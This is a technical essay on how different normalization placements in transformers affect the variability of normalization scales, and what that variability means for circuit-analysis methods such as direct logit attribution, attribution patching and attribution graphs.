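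That general confidence keeps growing during training. Loshchilov and Ginsburg tracked the average logit scale of an nGPT model with 8 billion parameters over 4 trillion training tokens. After a short initial phase, the scale grew logarithmically, so each doubling of the training time added about the same amount. Cosines can't exceed 1, so a model that becomes more certain eventually needs a larger multiplier. In an ordinary transformer, the rows of the output matrix can grow longer instead.

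The logit scale multiplies the gradient that the output layer passes back to the rest of the network, so this growth in its average acts like an unplanned change in the size of all gradients. Loshchilov and Ginsburg now divide the gradient by the average during the backward pass, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. This did not hurt performance in preliminary experiments.

The logit scale also needs careful tuning. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, different starting values and learning rates led to final average scales between 24 and 106, and the loss was up to 3.1% higher than with the standard settings. Replacing the separate scales with a single one for the whole vocabulary raised the loss by only 0.2%.

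NAG keeps a confidence value, ρ, for each position. A token's logit is ρ times the cosine between the final direction and that token's output embedding, so ρ acts as an inverse softmax temperature. A position where many gates opened ends with a larger ρ and therefore a sharper prediction for the same cosines.

One limitation is that a sublayer can raise ρ but not lower it, because √(1 + α²m²) is never below 1. If a late layer's output contradicts the current prediction, it has to change the stream's direction. Deeper NAG models ended with larger norms and therefore lower temperatures. Figliolia and Millidge point out that shorter embeddings, for example, could have canceled this increase, and they take the increase as a sign that deeper models make more confident predictions.

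### A spherical stream that learns addition but not permutations

Whether a fixed length helps may depend on the task. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, tested this with grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and learns the general rule only much later. Yildirim trained a single-layer transformer on modular addition, which here means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on 30% of all pairs and was tested on the rest.

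In the spherical version, the stream has norm 1 before each sublayer and after each addition. The rows of the output matrix also have norm 1, and the logits are 10 times the cosines between the stream and these rows. The design is stricter than nGPT in that it has no learned step sizes or logit scale. It is less strict in that it doesn't normalize the sublayers' outputs or constrain their weights, so the scale of the update can vary as it does in post-LN.

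| Task | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | Spherical, with weight decay | Spherical, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, lower learning rate | 54,160 | 51,240 | 2,400 | 2,480 |
| Addition, higher learning rate | 7,800 | 7,300 | 1,560 | 820 |
| Multiplication | 28,220 | 31,360 | 2,320 | 2,200 |
| Permutations | 39,900 (8 of 10 runs) | 38,250 (8 of 10 runs) | never | never |

The numbers are passes through the training data until the model generalized, averaged over ten runs. On addition and multiplication, the spherical models learned the rule without a separate memorization phase. Limiting only the output matrix of the LayerNorm model did not remove the delay on addition, which suggests that the stream's fixed length contributed to the speedup.

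The last task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects, where the order of the two matters. All 20 spherical runs memorized the training examples, but their accuracy on new ones stayed near chance for 100,000 passes.

Yildirim attributes the failure to the sphere, which suits some solutions better than others. Networks that learn modular addition usually represent the numbers as positions on circles and add by rotating, which requires only angles. Known solutions for permutations instead use groups of related permutations. The limit on the logits can't explain the failure by itself, because a multiplier of 10 still allows a probability of about 99.5% in both tasks.

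Addition can also be sped up without a fixed length. LayerNorm models whose attention weighted all tokens equally avoided the delay too, and they succeeded in all ten runs.

The spherical models learned addition with the same kind of circuit as the ordinary ones, which is the most useful result for circuit analysis. Keeping only the five strongest frequencies, which correspond to circles of different step lengths, preserved more than 99% of the accuracy in both kinds of model. The circuit was somewhat cleaner in the spherical model without weight decay, where a single frequency explained up to 63% of the variation in the MLP activations it fit best, compared with 54% in the LayerNorm model. With weight decay, the figure was at most 29%, so a fixed length doesn't guarantee a cleaner circuit.

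nGPT's success on language seems to conflict with the failure on permutations, since language surely involves many kinds of structure. Yildirim attributes the difference to nGPT's learned step sizes and scaling factors, which let a model loosen the constraint where it doesn't fit. A direct test would be to add these parameters to the spherical model one at a time and see whether it learns permutations.

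## How much the scale varies in each design

The designs have to be compared by how much the scale itself varies, because a bound on the stream's norm does not bound that variation. The scale can change when a write is removed, and it can differ between tokens. Arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the change from removing a write, but the differences between tokens have to be measured.

### Removing one write

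Suppose a write is orthogonal to the rest of the vector that sets the scale, and holds a share s of that vector's squared norm. The rest holds 1 − s, so removing the write multiplies the scale by

√(1 − s)

For small shares, the scale falls by about s/2. A write with 2% of the squared norm changes it by about 1%.

The table applies this to each design, using idealized arithmetic rather than measurements. The last column shows how far the scale would fall if the write pointed in the same direction as the rest of the vector.

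| Case | Share s if orthogonal | Fall in scale if orthogonal | Fall if in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN, the last layer's writes at 4.5% growth per layer | 8.4% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Pre-LN, the write behind GPT-2 Medium's first-token jump | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Post-LN, a write as long as the stream | 50% | 29% | 50% |
| DeepNorm with 24 layers, at initialization | 0.08% | 0.04% | 2.7% |
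| DeepNorm with 24 layers, a write as long as the stream | 13% | 6.5% | 28% |
| Sandwich norm, one of 48 equal writes | 2.1% | 1.0% | 13% |
| nGPT, initial step size of 0.05 | 0.28% | 0.14% | 5% |
| nGPT, learned step size of 0.37 | 26% | 14% | 37% |

In the two pre-LN rows, the direction makes no difference because the calculation starts from measured norms, and removing the writes returns the stream to its earlier norm. The growth rate comes from GPT-2 XL, and Baroni and colleagues measured the jump, from about 500 to 3,600.

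The other rows assume a length for the write, so its direction matters a great deal. If the write is ρ times as long as the rest of the vector and at an angle θ to it, removing it multiplies the scale by

1 / √(1 + ρ² + 2ρ cos θ)

For a short write, the scale falls by roughly ρ cos θ + ρ²/2. The second term is tiny when ρ is small, so even slight alignment can outweigh it. At nGPT's initial step size, ρ is 0.053, and a cosine of 0.026 doubles the effect. Two random vectors with 1,024 entries often have a cosine that large by chance. The effect is still small, but the figures of 0.04% and 0.14% are too precise to rely on for any particular write.

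Removing a write that points against the rest of the vector raises the scale. In post-LN, such a write can cancel the stream almost completely, so there is no limit to how much the scale can rise.

The effect of removing a write also depends on the write's position. The sandwich-norm figure of 1% applies only after all 48 writes. After four equal writes, each accounts for a quarter of the squared norm, so removing one lowers the scale by 13%. In pre-LN, a write's share of the squared norm shrinks as the stream grows. At 4.5% growth per layer, a write that stays orthogonal to everything added later has a quarter of its original share after about 16 layers. For post-LN, DeepNorm and nGPT, the table gives the effect on the normalization directly after the write. That normalization resets the stream's length, so removing the write affects later scales only by changing the stream's direction and,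 through it, later writes.

DeepNorm and nGPT thus start training with very steady scales, but they can lose much of this advantage as their writes or step sizes grow. QK-normalization is not in the table because it leaves the stream's scale the same as in pre-LN. A write that makes up half of a key's squared norm would still change that key's scale by 29%.

### Measuring the spread between tokens

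The table doesn't show how much the scale differs between tokens. If every token received a write of the same relative length at the same angle, removing that write could change the scale considerably even though all tokens had the same scale.

The usual measure of spread is the coefficient of variation, or CV:

CV = standard deviation of the scale over tokens / average scale

To compute the CV, an analyst runs many texts through the model, records the scale of every token at one normalization layer, and applies the formula. The analyst should then repeat the calculation without the first position and any other special tokens with very large norms. Each layer needs its own CV, because pooling layers would mix the scale's growth across layers with its spread across tokens.

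The first token can dominate the CV, and including it makes the CV depend on prompt length. In the earlier example, where the first token has ten times the scale of all others, the CV is 142% for a prompt of 10 tokens, 98% for 64 tokens and 39% for 512 tokens. Without the first token, it is zero at all three lengths.

The norm would vary somewhat even if the stream were random. For a vector with d independent, normally distributed entries, the CV of the norm is about 1/√(2d), which is 2.6% for 768 entries and 1.1% for 4,096. This is why Kedia and colleagues could treat LayerNorm's scale as constant in their theory of wide models at initialization.

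The scale is proportional to the norm of the vector being normalized (after centering, in LayerNorm). In pre-LN and sandwich norm, the vector normalized at a sublayer's input is the residual stream, so published coefficients of variation of the stream's norm also describe the scale there. In post-LN, the published norms are measured after the stream is divided by the scale, so they can't be used to tell how much the scale varies.

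### Values for pre-LN and sandwich norm

The most useful figures come from research on steering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its residual stream. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured the coefficient of variation (CV) of the stream's norm three quarters of the way through seven models. They averaged the results over ten collections of text, including news, code and scientific papers.

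| Model | Design | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B Instruct | Pre-LN | 6.0% | 365% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | Pre-LN | 7.7% | 221% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Pre-LN | 7.2% | 479% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Pre-LN | 8.8% | 126% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | Pre-LN | 8.0% | 140% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B Instruct | Pre-LN | 8.8% | 150% | 15.7% |
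| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Sandwich norm | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

The ranking depends on which tokens are included. Gemma 2 has by far the largest spread at the last prompt token but the smallest over all prompt tokens. The very high pre-LN figures in the middle column come largely from the first few positions, where attention sinks have unusual norms. After those positions, the spread settles at a much lower level in Llama and Qwen but stays high in many Gemma layers.

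No column gives the CV over all tokens but the first token. The closest substitute is probably the CV over generated tokens, which is only somewhat larger for Gemma than for the instruction-tuned pre-LN models.

Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's large spread comes from what they call its post-norm architecture. But Gemma 2 normalizes the inputs and outputs of its sublayers, not the running sum, so nothing on the main path evens out the tokens' norms. We also can't tell from a single Gemma model whether the cause is the placement of normalization or something else about how Google trained it. The spread also varies with the text, as Gemma's CV at the last prompt token was 17% on one set of medical questions and 88% on scientific papers.

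A second set of measurements suggests that the scale in Gemma 2 isn't always uneven. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measured the last token of 40 prompts and averaged over layers. The CV was 3.6% in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 2.7% in the 27-billion-parameter one. In five pre-LN models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, it was between 2.3% and 3.2%.

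These prompts were short questions with nearly the same instructions, and the published examples all end with "Final answer:". This similarity probably explains the low spread. Guda attributes the low spread partly to normalization layers that constrain the stream's norm, but in pre-LN those layers act only on the input to each sublayer. The two studies used different Gemma sizes, so the comparison isn't exact, but the choice of prompts seems to matter more than the difference between pre-LN and sandwich norm.

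Other, less direct evidence on pre-LN comes from Figliolia and Millidge, who found differences in norm among streams with similar directions. If the norms were normally distributed, these differences would correspond to a coefficient of variation of about 15–23%.

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) describes the scale in GPT-2 as varying little between runs, except at the first position and at end-of-text tokens. To replace LayerNorm, it used one constant for ordinary tokens and another for the first position at every normalization layer. End-of-text tokens needed the second constant only at the normalization that feeds the attention values. The constants came from 16 prompts, and the model still needed fine-tuning afterward.

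### Values for the other designs

Measurements of post-LN models show that residual stream norms vary little, but not how large they are. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) reports an average coefficient of variation of 12% for the norms of vectors entering BERT's layers. The previous normalization had already removed most of the differences in norm between tokens.

The same problem affects a comparison by Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*. They ran about 739,000 sentences from books through two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For each token in the vocabulary, they averaged the squared norm over all its occurrences, then calculated the CV of these averages. The lowest CV in any layer was smaller in BERT and RoBERTa, which use post-LN, than in GPT-2. In the middle of BERT-base, for example, the typical norms of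 "once" and "winked" differed by less than 1%. Averaging over occurrences also hides differences between contexts, so even for GPT-2 their CV is not the CV of the scale over tokens.

The stream's norm can be a misleading guide to how much the scale varies. In the three post-LN updates worked through earlier, the CV of the new streams' norms is zero, but the CV of the scales is 47%.

A literature search found no published CV for the scale that post-LN divides by, the scales in DeepNorm and nGPT, the query and key scales in QK-normalization, or the output scales in sandwich norm. In nGPT and NAG, every token's input to a sublayer has the same norm by design, so the CV there is zero. This doesn't determine how much the divisor in nGPT's update varies.

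### Why released models are hard to compare

Released models differ in far more than their normalization. The two versions of Llama-3.1 8B have the same architecture, but the CV over generated tokens was 89.6% in the base version and 12.5% after instruction tuning.

Experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues show how much the training setup can matter. The table gives their results when they kept pre-LN and changed something else. They report the largest activation rather than a CV, but this activation strongly affects the scale of the first token.

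| Change to the pre-LN model | Largest activation |
|---|---|
| None | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 1,447 |
| Longer averaging of squared gradients in the optimizer | 1,855 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 1,848 |
| Attention heads with 8 entries instead of 128 | 291 |

With very small attention heads, the pre-LN model had a smaller maximum than the sandwich-norm model's 520, though its perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.3. Someone comparing two released models could easily mistake this effect of head size for an effect of normalization.

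Depth changes the number of writes to the stream, and therefore how much each one contributes to the scale. In sandwich norm, gains change the length of the writes. In post-LN, they also change the stream's norm after the division, so the stream's spread can differ even when the scales are the same.

The size of the embedding also affects how much the scale varies. When Li and colleagues normalized the embedding of a pre-LN model, the embedding's norm rose from about 2 to 45, and the model's perplexity rose by 0.4. If the first write is orthogonal to the embedding and has norm 10, removing it would lower the scale by 80% with the small embedding and by 2.4% with the large one. Kim and colleagues' version of sandwich norm also normalizes the embedding, so part of any difference from pre-LN in the early layers could come from this step.

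Training every design with identical settings doesn't necessarily make the comparison fair. In the same team's experiments, post-LN and DeepNorm diverged at learning rates where pre-LN and Peri-LN still trained and reached perplexities equal to two decimal places. At a rate low enough for post-LN, pre-LN ends with a worse perplexity than it could reach at a higher rate. But if each design gets its own best rate, the difference in rates can also affect the activations.

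### Evidence from designs trained alike

Controlled experiments still deserve the most weight, and they suggest that output normalization makes the first token less extreme. Gahtan and colleagues measured first-token ratios in small Gemma-style models. In a 512-token text where all the other tokens had equal norms, those ratios would give a CV of about 2% with output normalization and 20% without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a lower maximum activation with sandwich norm, which is consistent with this. Neither result shows how much ordinary tokens differ from one another, the measure on which Gemma 2 looked worst.

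The closest controlled evidence for post-LN comes from the students that Ren and colleagues trained to imitate a larger model. If document-boundary tokens accounted for all the spread in the grown pre-LN student, its CV after the first three layers would be about 160% with those tokens and zero without them. If the post-LN student's gains were close to 1, its CV would be at most 19%, but this figure again describes the stream after normalization.

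Kim and colleagues trained post-LN, pre-LN and Peri-LN models on the same data, but they plotted the stream's variance by layer, not how much its scale varies between tokens. Their models would suit a direct comparison, which would require recording the number each normalization layer divides by, for the same texts in every model, and reporting the CV at each layer with and without the special tokens.

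## What a steadier scale changes in circuit analysis

How well a linear approximation works depends on how steady each scale is and on how many scales lie between a component and the output. Post-LN divides the whole stream after every sublayer, so an early write passes through many more scales than in pre-LN. This could make the approximation worse even if each scale varied less.

### Counting the scales on a path

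On a direct path, a write stays in the residual stream, and no other component uses it before the output matrix does. The table shows how many scales divide the first sublayer's write in a 24-layer model (48 sublayers).

| Design | Direct path to the output | Path through one later MLP block |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 1 | 2 |
| Sandwich norm | 2 | 4 |
| Post-LN or DeepNorm | 48 | 48 |
| nGPT | 49 | 50 |

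In pre-LN, only the final normalization divides the write. Sandwich norm also divides it once before adding it to the stream. In post-LN and DeepNorm, the write passes through its own sublayer's normalization and all 47 later ones. nGPT has the same 48 divisions on the main path and also normalizes the sublayer's output.

Sending a path through a later MLP block adds an input scale in pre-LN, an output scale in nGPT, and both in sandwich norm. It adds no scale in post-LN, because the block's output rejoins the main path just before the next normalization. Two post-LN paths that start at the same write and stay at the same token therefore cross the same scales, so those scales can't affect which path is stronger. In pre-LN, a path through three later blocks crosses four scales and the direct path crosses one, which is the difficulty Elhage and colleagues described. Attention removes this advantage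 of post-LN, because a head moves information to another token, which has its own scales.

QK-normalization leaves these counts unchanged if the analyst takes the attention pattern as given. Explaining the pattern also involves the query and key scales. For a query that can attend to 100 tokens, each head has 101 of these, one for the query and one for each token's key. Without QK-normalization, pre-LN attention depends on 100 input scales, which all heads in the layer share.

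### How small errors compound

On a single prompt, an analyst can record every normalization scale and freeze it, so splitting the output into contributions is as exact with 48 scales as with one. An analyst who reads a circuit from the weights has to replace each scale with a constant, and each replacement adds an error.

If n scales have small, independent relative errors of size e, the relative error of their product is about e√n. For 48 scales with errors of 5%, this is about 35%. If all the errors have the same sign, they compound instead of partly cancelling.

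| Error in each scale | 2 scales, independent errors | 48 scales, independent errors | 48 scales, all too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 7% | product 1.6 times too large |
| 2% | 2.8% | 14% | product 2.6 times too large |
| 5% | 7% | 35% | product 10 times too large |

A design can therefore have steadier scales and still be harder to linearize. Figliolia and Millidge's measurements suggested a spread of roughly 15–23% for pre-LN streams with similar directions. To match 15% on the direct path from the first sublayer, each post-LN scale could have an error of only about 2.2%, even if the errors were independent. Published measurements don't show how one token's post-LN scales vary together across layers, so it is unknown whether the errors are independent.

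In post-LN, the error from treating the normalization scales as constants depends on where the components are. The last sublayer's output passes through only one scale, as it does in pre-LN. Two heads in the same layer share all their scales, so errors in the constants can't change which has the larger direct contribution. A comparison between the first sublayer and the fortieth depends on the 39 scales they don't share, and independent errors of 5% in each would combine to about 31%.

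Interventions raise a similar problem. If an analyst removes one write and keeps the others fixed, only the final scale on a direct path can change in pre-LN, but every later scale can change in post-LN.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

The steadiest possible scale is a constant one. Baroni and colleagues produced models with constant scales by fine-tuning four sizes of GPT-2 on a small fraction of the amount of data used to train them originally. They replaced the computed scale with a fixed average in one normalization layer at a time, and trained the model between replacements.

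The queries and keys shared one normalization, while the values, the MLP block and the final output matrix each had their own, so that each could be removed at a different time. The MLP normalizations were removed first, from the first layer to the last, then the attention normalizations, and finally the one before the output matrix. Removing the MLP normalizations caused the largest jump in loss, but gradients exploded most often when the value normalizations were removed.

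The team applied its penalty on uneven scales only at the final normalization, because every token's stream passes through it. The penalty fell quickly at the start of fine-tuning, and the main loss had fewer spikes than in runs without it. An early version of the procedure, which lacked the penalty, worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

The table shows the drop in performance, measured as loss on The Pile, a large collection of varied texts. The team left out texts with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data, such as control characters.

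| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.10 in the three smaller models and by 0.025 in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with the original models. Perplexity rose by about 8–10% and 3%, respectively. Fine-tuning accounts for part of the increase in loss, and for most of it in GPT-2 Large. Training longer didn't close the remaining gap between the versions with and without LayerNorm.

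GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm also fails badly on rare inputs. On the unfiltered texts, a handful of sequences raised its average loss to 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. The final normalization ordinarily limits the length of the vector passed to the output matrix, and without it an unusual token can probably produce enormous logits.

The original paper concluded that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modeling. Its 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models can perform comparably without it. This fits the evidence better, since all the models belong to one family from 2019.

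### What direct logit attribution leaves out

Direct logit attribution credits each component with its share of a logit, using the frozen final scale. The direct effect instead uses the scale recomputed without the component's write. Let x be the final stream after subtracting the mean, c the component's write (also centered), and u the direction that the output matrix reads for one token. Then

attribution = u·c / σ

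direct effect = u·x / σ − u·(x − c) / σ′

where σ is the frozen scale and σ′ is the scale after the removal. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

direct effect − attribution = u·(x − c) · (1/σ − 1/σ′)

The error is thus the contribution of everything else, multiplied by the change in 1/σ. Suppose a head contributes 0.3 to a logit, all other components contribute 10, and removing the head lowers the scale by 1%. The other components' contribution then rises to 10.1, so the logit falls from 10.3 to 10.1. Direct logit attribution gives the head 0.3, but its direct effect is 0.2, so a 1% change in the scale causes an error half as large as the effect.

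Baroni and colleagues found errors of about this size in GPT-2 Small. They tested every attention head on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. The average error was 49% (95% confidence interval 30–66%), and it was 58% in the version fine-tuned with LayerNorm. Without LayerNorm the error was zero, which follows from the formula because σ′ equals σ.

The figure of 49% probably overstates the problem for many circuit studies. A single logit includes any amount shared by all tokens' logits, which the softmax ignores. Studies therefore often measure the difference between two logits, such as those for a correct name and a wrong one. If a head contributes 0.5 to a difference of 3, the same 1% change in the scale reduces its effect to about 0.475, so direct logit attribution is off by 5%.

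In these examples, rescaling makes up for part of the removed head's contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirmed that this happens in trained models, on the tokens where a head had its largest direct effects. In one test, the researchers replaced the output of a head in Pythia-160M's last layer with its output on other text and compared the final scale before and after. They also separated the final normalization's share of self-repair from that of later heads and MLP blocks, but found self-repair too noisy to summarize easily.

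### Why attribution patching did not improve

Activation patching tests a component by running the model on two similar prompts and copying that component's activation from one run into the other. It requires a separate run for each component. Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a faster estimate, which multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. The estimate assumes that the output responds linearly to the change in activation.

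Researchers had expected LayerNorm to be a major source of error in this estimate. Its derivative is zero for changes along the current residual stream vector, which is correct for tiny changes but can be badly wrong when a patch replaces much of the vector.

Baroni and colleagues tested whether removing LayerNorm makes attribution patching more accurate. They used 480 prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something, and patched the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching is known to work poorly. Removing LayerNorm didn't help. The improvement averaged −0.026 per layer, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the estimates were slightly worse if anything.

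The two methods respond differently because they involve different parts of the model. Direct logit attribution traces a component's write from the final residual stream to the logits, and normalization is the only nonlinear step on that path. The effect of patching an earlier layer also passes through every later attention pattern and MLP activation. Suppose one of two tokens has an attention score 10 points above the other's, which gives it 99.995% of the weight. If a patch removes that lead, the token's weight falls to 50%, but the gradient-based estimate is a drop of only 0.05 percentage points.

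Attribution patching also lets the scale vary, because its gradient includes an estimate of how the scale will change, which direct logit attribution leaves out. This estimate is good if the patch mainly lengthens or shortens the stream, but it overstates the change by about a factor of two when the patch removes a short write orthogonal to everything else. Constant scales should therefore remove some error, though other nonlinear steps evidently contribute more.

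Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, reach the same conclusion by a different route. They write the error as

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. H covers everything between the patched component and the output. They found that the curvature of this whole route was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. In their explanation, they count LayerNorm among the nearly linear steps under normal conditions. They don't test that assumption separately, but it agrees with the result in GPT-2 Small.

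Adding the term ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate requires one extra backward pass. With five smaller steps instead of one, the correction reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1 8B with its normalization layers intact.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradients with a different set of coefficients. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956. Its rules apply to whole layers, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of normalization, but it shows that the estimate can improve greatly without a change to the model.

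### Neurons that act through the final scale

Freezing the final scale can hide a component's main function. For example, it hides how the confidence neurons mentioned earlier make predictions less certain, which they do by raising the norm of the final stream. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied these neurons in the last MLP block and called them entropy neurons.

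These neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly affect the logits directly. In GPT-2 Small, they write almost entirely into about 12 of the stream's 768 dimensions, which have almost no effect through the output matrix.

Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens whose logits differ by 3, which gives the better one a probability of 95.3%. A write that is orthogonal to the residual stream and half as long raises the scale by 12%. If the write has no direct effect on the logits, their difference falls to 2.68 and the probability to 93.6%. Direct logit attribution would give the neurons that produced this write no credit for the change.

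To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activation of each of six confidence neurons with its average and measured the change in loss, first with the scale recomputed and then with it frozen. They did the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Freezing the scale barely changed the result for the random neurons, but it removed much of the confidence neurons' effect, and in some cases most of it. The team found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, the first-generation Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B.

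Confidence neurons seem to protect the model against confident mistakes. When a text repeats an earlier passage, an induction head makes the model very confident in its next-token prediction, and these neurons reduce that confidence. This raises the loss when the prediction is right and lowers it when the prediction is wrong.

This mechanism cannot work in a model that does not compute a scale. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three leading confidence neurons in all versions of GPT-2 Medium. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. The team doubts that the disabled neurons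 explain all of this, since every sublayer now also receives input vectors whose lengths vary more.

With a very steady final scale, the model therefore has to control its confidence some other way. In a sandwich-norm model with equal gains, the last MLP block's output has the same length for every token. A neuron that writes into dimensions the output matrix ignores takes up part of this fixed length, which shrinks the block's other contributions. Such a neuron could still control confidence, but not in the same way as in GPT-2.

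### How attribution graphs treat the scales

Current circuit-tracing tools freeze the scales for one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first train transcoders, which reproduce the output of MLP blocks using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes include the active features and whose edges show how much each feature directly contributes to later features and the logits.

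The method freezes all attention patterns and normalization scales so that these contributions add up exactly. It also adds nodes for whatever the transcoders don't reproduce. The graph then matches the original model's output on that prompt, however much the scales vary on other prompts.

The frozen model's match with the original doesn't guarantee that it predicts the effects of interventions correctly. Ameisen and colleagues compare the frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which is exact at one point but can diverge from the function elsewhere. When they changed features in the original model, the effects were generally of the kind the graphs predicted, with some deviations. Steadier scales could reduce these deviations, but so could unfreezing the attention patterns.

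Constant scales could also help with reading connections from the weights without choosing a prompt. But the team found that many features have large connecting weights even though they don't work together on real text, and constant scales wouldn't remove this interference.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) implements the method as an open-source library, with transcoders for Llama-3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Qwen3 uses QK-normalization, but its query and key scales affect only the attention patterns. The method freezes those patterns, so the graph shows neither the scales nor why a head attends where it does. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, has since added graphs that also trace attention patterns. In a QK-normalized model, any such analysis has to account for the query and key scales.

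Gemma 2 is a sandwich-norm model, so it normalizes each MLP output before adding it to the residual stream. According to the model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*, the transcoders take the MLP block's normalized input and reproduce its output after this second normalization. Each feature therefore adds a fixed direction to the stream in proportion to its activation, and the graph has no separate MLP output scale to freeze.

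This is convenient, but it changes how the model appears to respond to an intervention. In the real MLP block, increasing one neuron's output raises the output scale and shrinks the other neurons' contributions, whereas a transcoder feature can grow without changing the other features' contributions. The transcoder can therefore learn the correct total for ordinary text and still get it wrong after an intervention.

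Attention outputs have no transcoder to absorb their scale. Hanna and colleagues don't discuss Gemma's attention output normalization separately, but the contributions can add up exactly only if the library freezes the normalization's scale too.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) makes the same split for Gemma 3. The team trained sparse autoencoders, which decompose an activation into features, on all model sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For MLP blocks, they used the output after normalization. For attention, they used the heads' outputs before both the output matrix and the normalization, so an analyst who wants to know what an attention feature adds to the stream still has to divide by the recorded scale. Typical activation norms differed by orders of magnitude between layers and between places within a layer, so the team divided the activations at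 each place by one fixed number during training and folded that number into the autoencoder weights afterward.

### Circuit studies beyond pre-LN

Sandwich norm is the only alternative to pre-LN with noticeable circuit research, mostly because Google released Gemma with interpretability tools. Hanna and colleagues traced how Gemma 2 2B completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their graph included features for Texas between Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they reversed and strengthened the Texas features and strongly activated features for California, the most likely answer changed to Sacramento, and the probability of Austin fell from 44% to 9%. The intervention supports the proposed circuit but is too coarse to measure how accurate the frozen scales are.

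*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* relies less on linearity. It places sparse autoencoders at intervals in the residual stream and searches for a small set of features that preserves the model's behavior. The layers in between can run with their normalization intact. The researchers found this search more effective than choosing features by attribution patching. Circuit tracing also now works on Gemma 3, after an update to the library that Neuronpedia runs.

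Circuit studies of the remaining designs are rare. For post-LN, the main example is Sandmann and colleagues' study of a chess network that uses DeepNorm. A literature search found no circuit study of nGPT. The closest is Yildirim's study of a single-layer spherical transformer, but that model has no learned step sizes and was used only on small mathematical tasks.

The search also found no study that traced the same circuit in language models that differ only in where they normalize. The closest is the patching experiment on GPT-2 Small with and without LayerNorm, in which even perfectly constant scales did not make the estimates more accurate.
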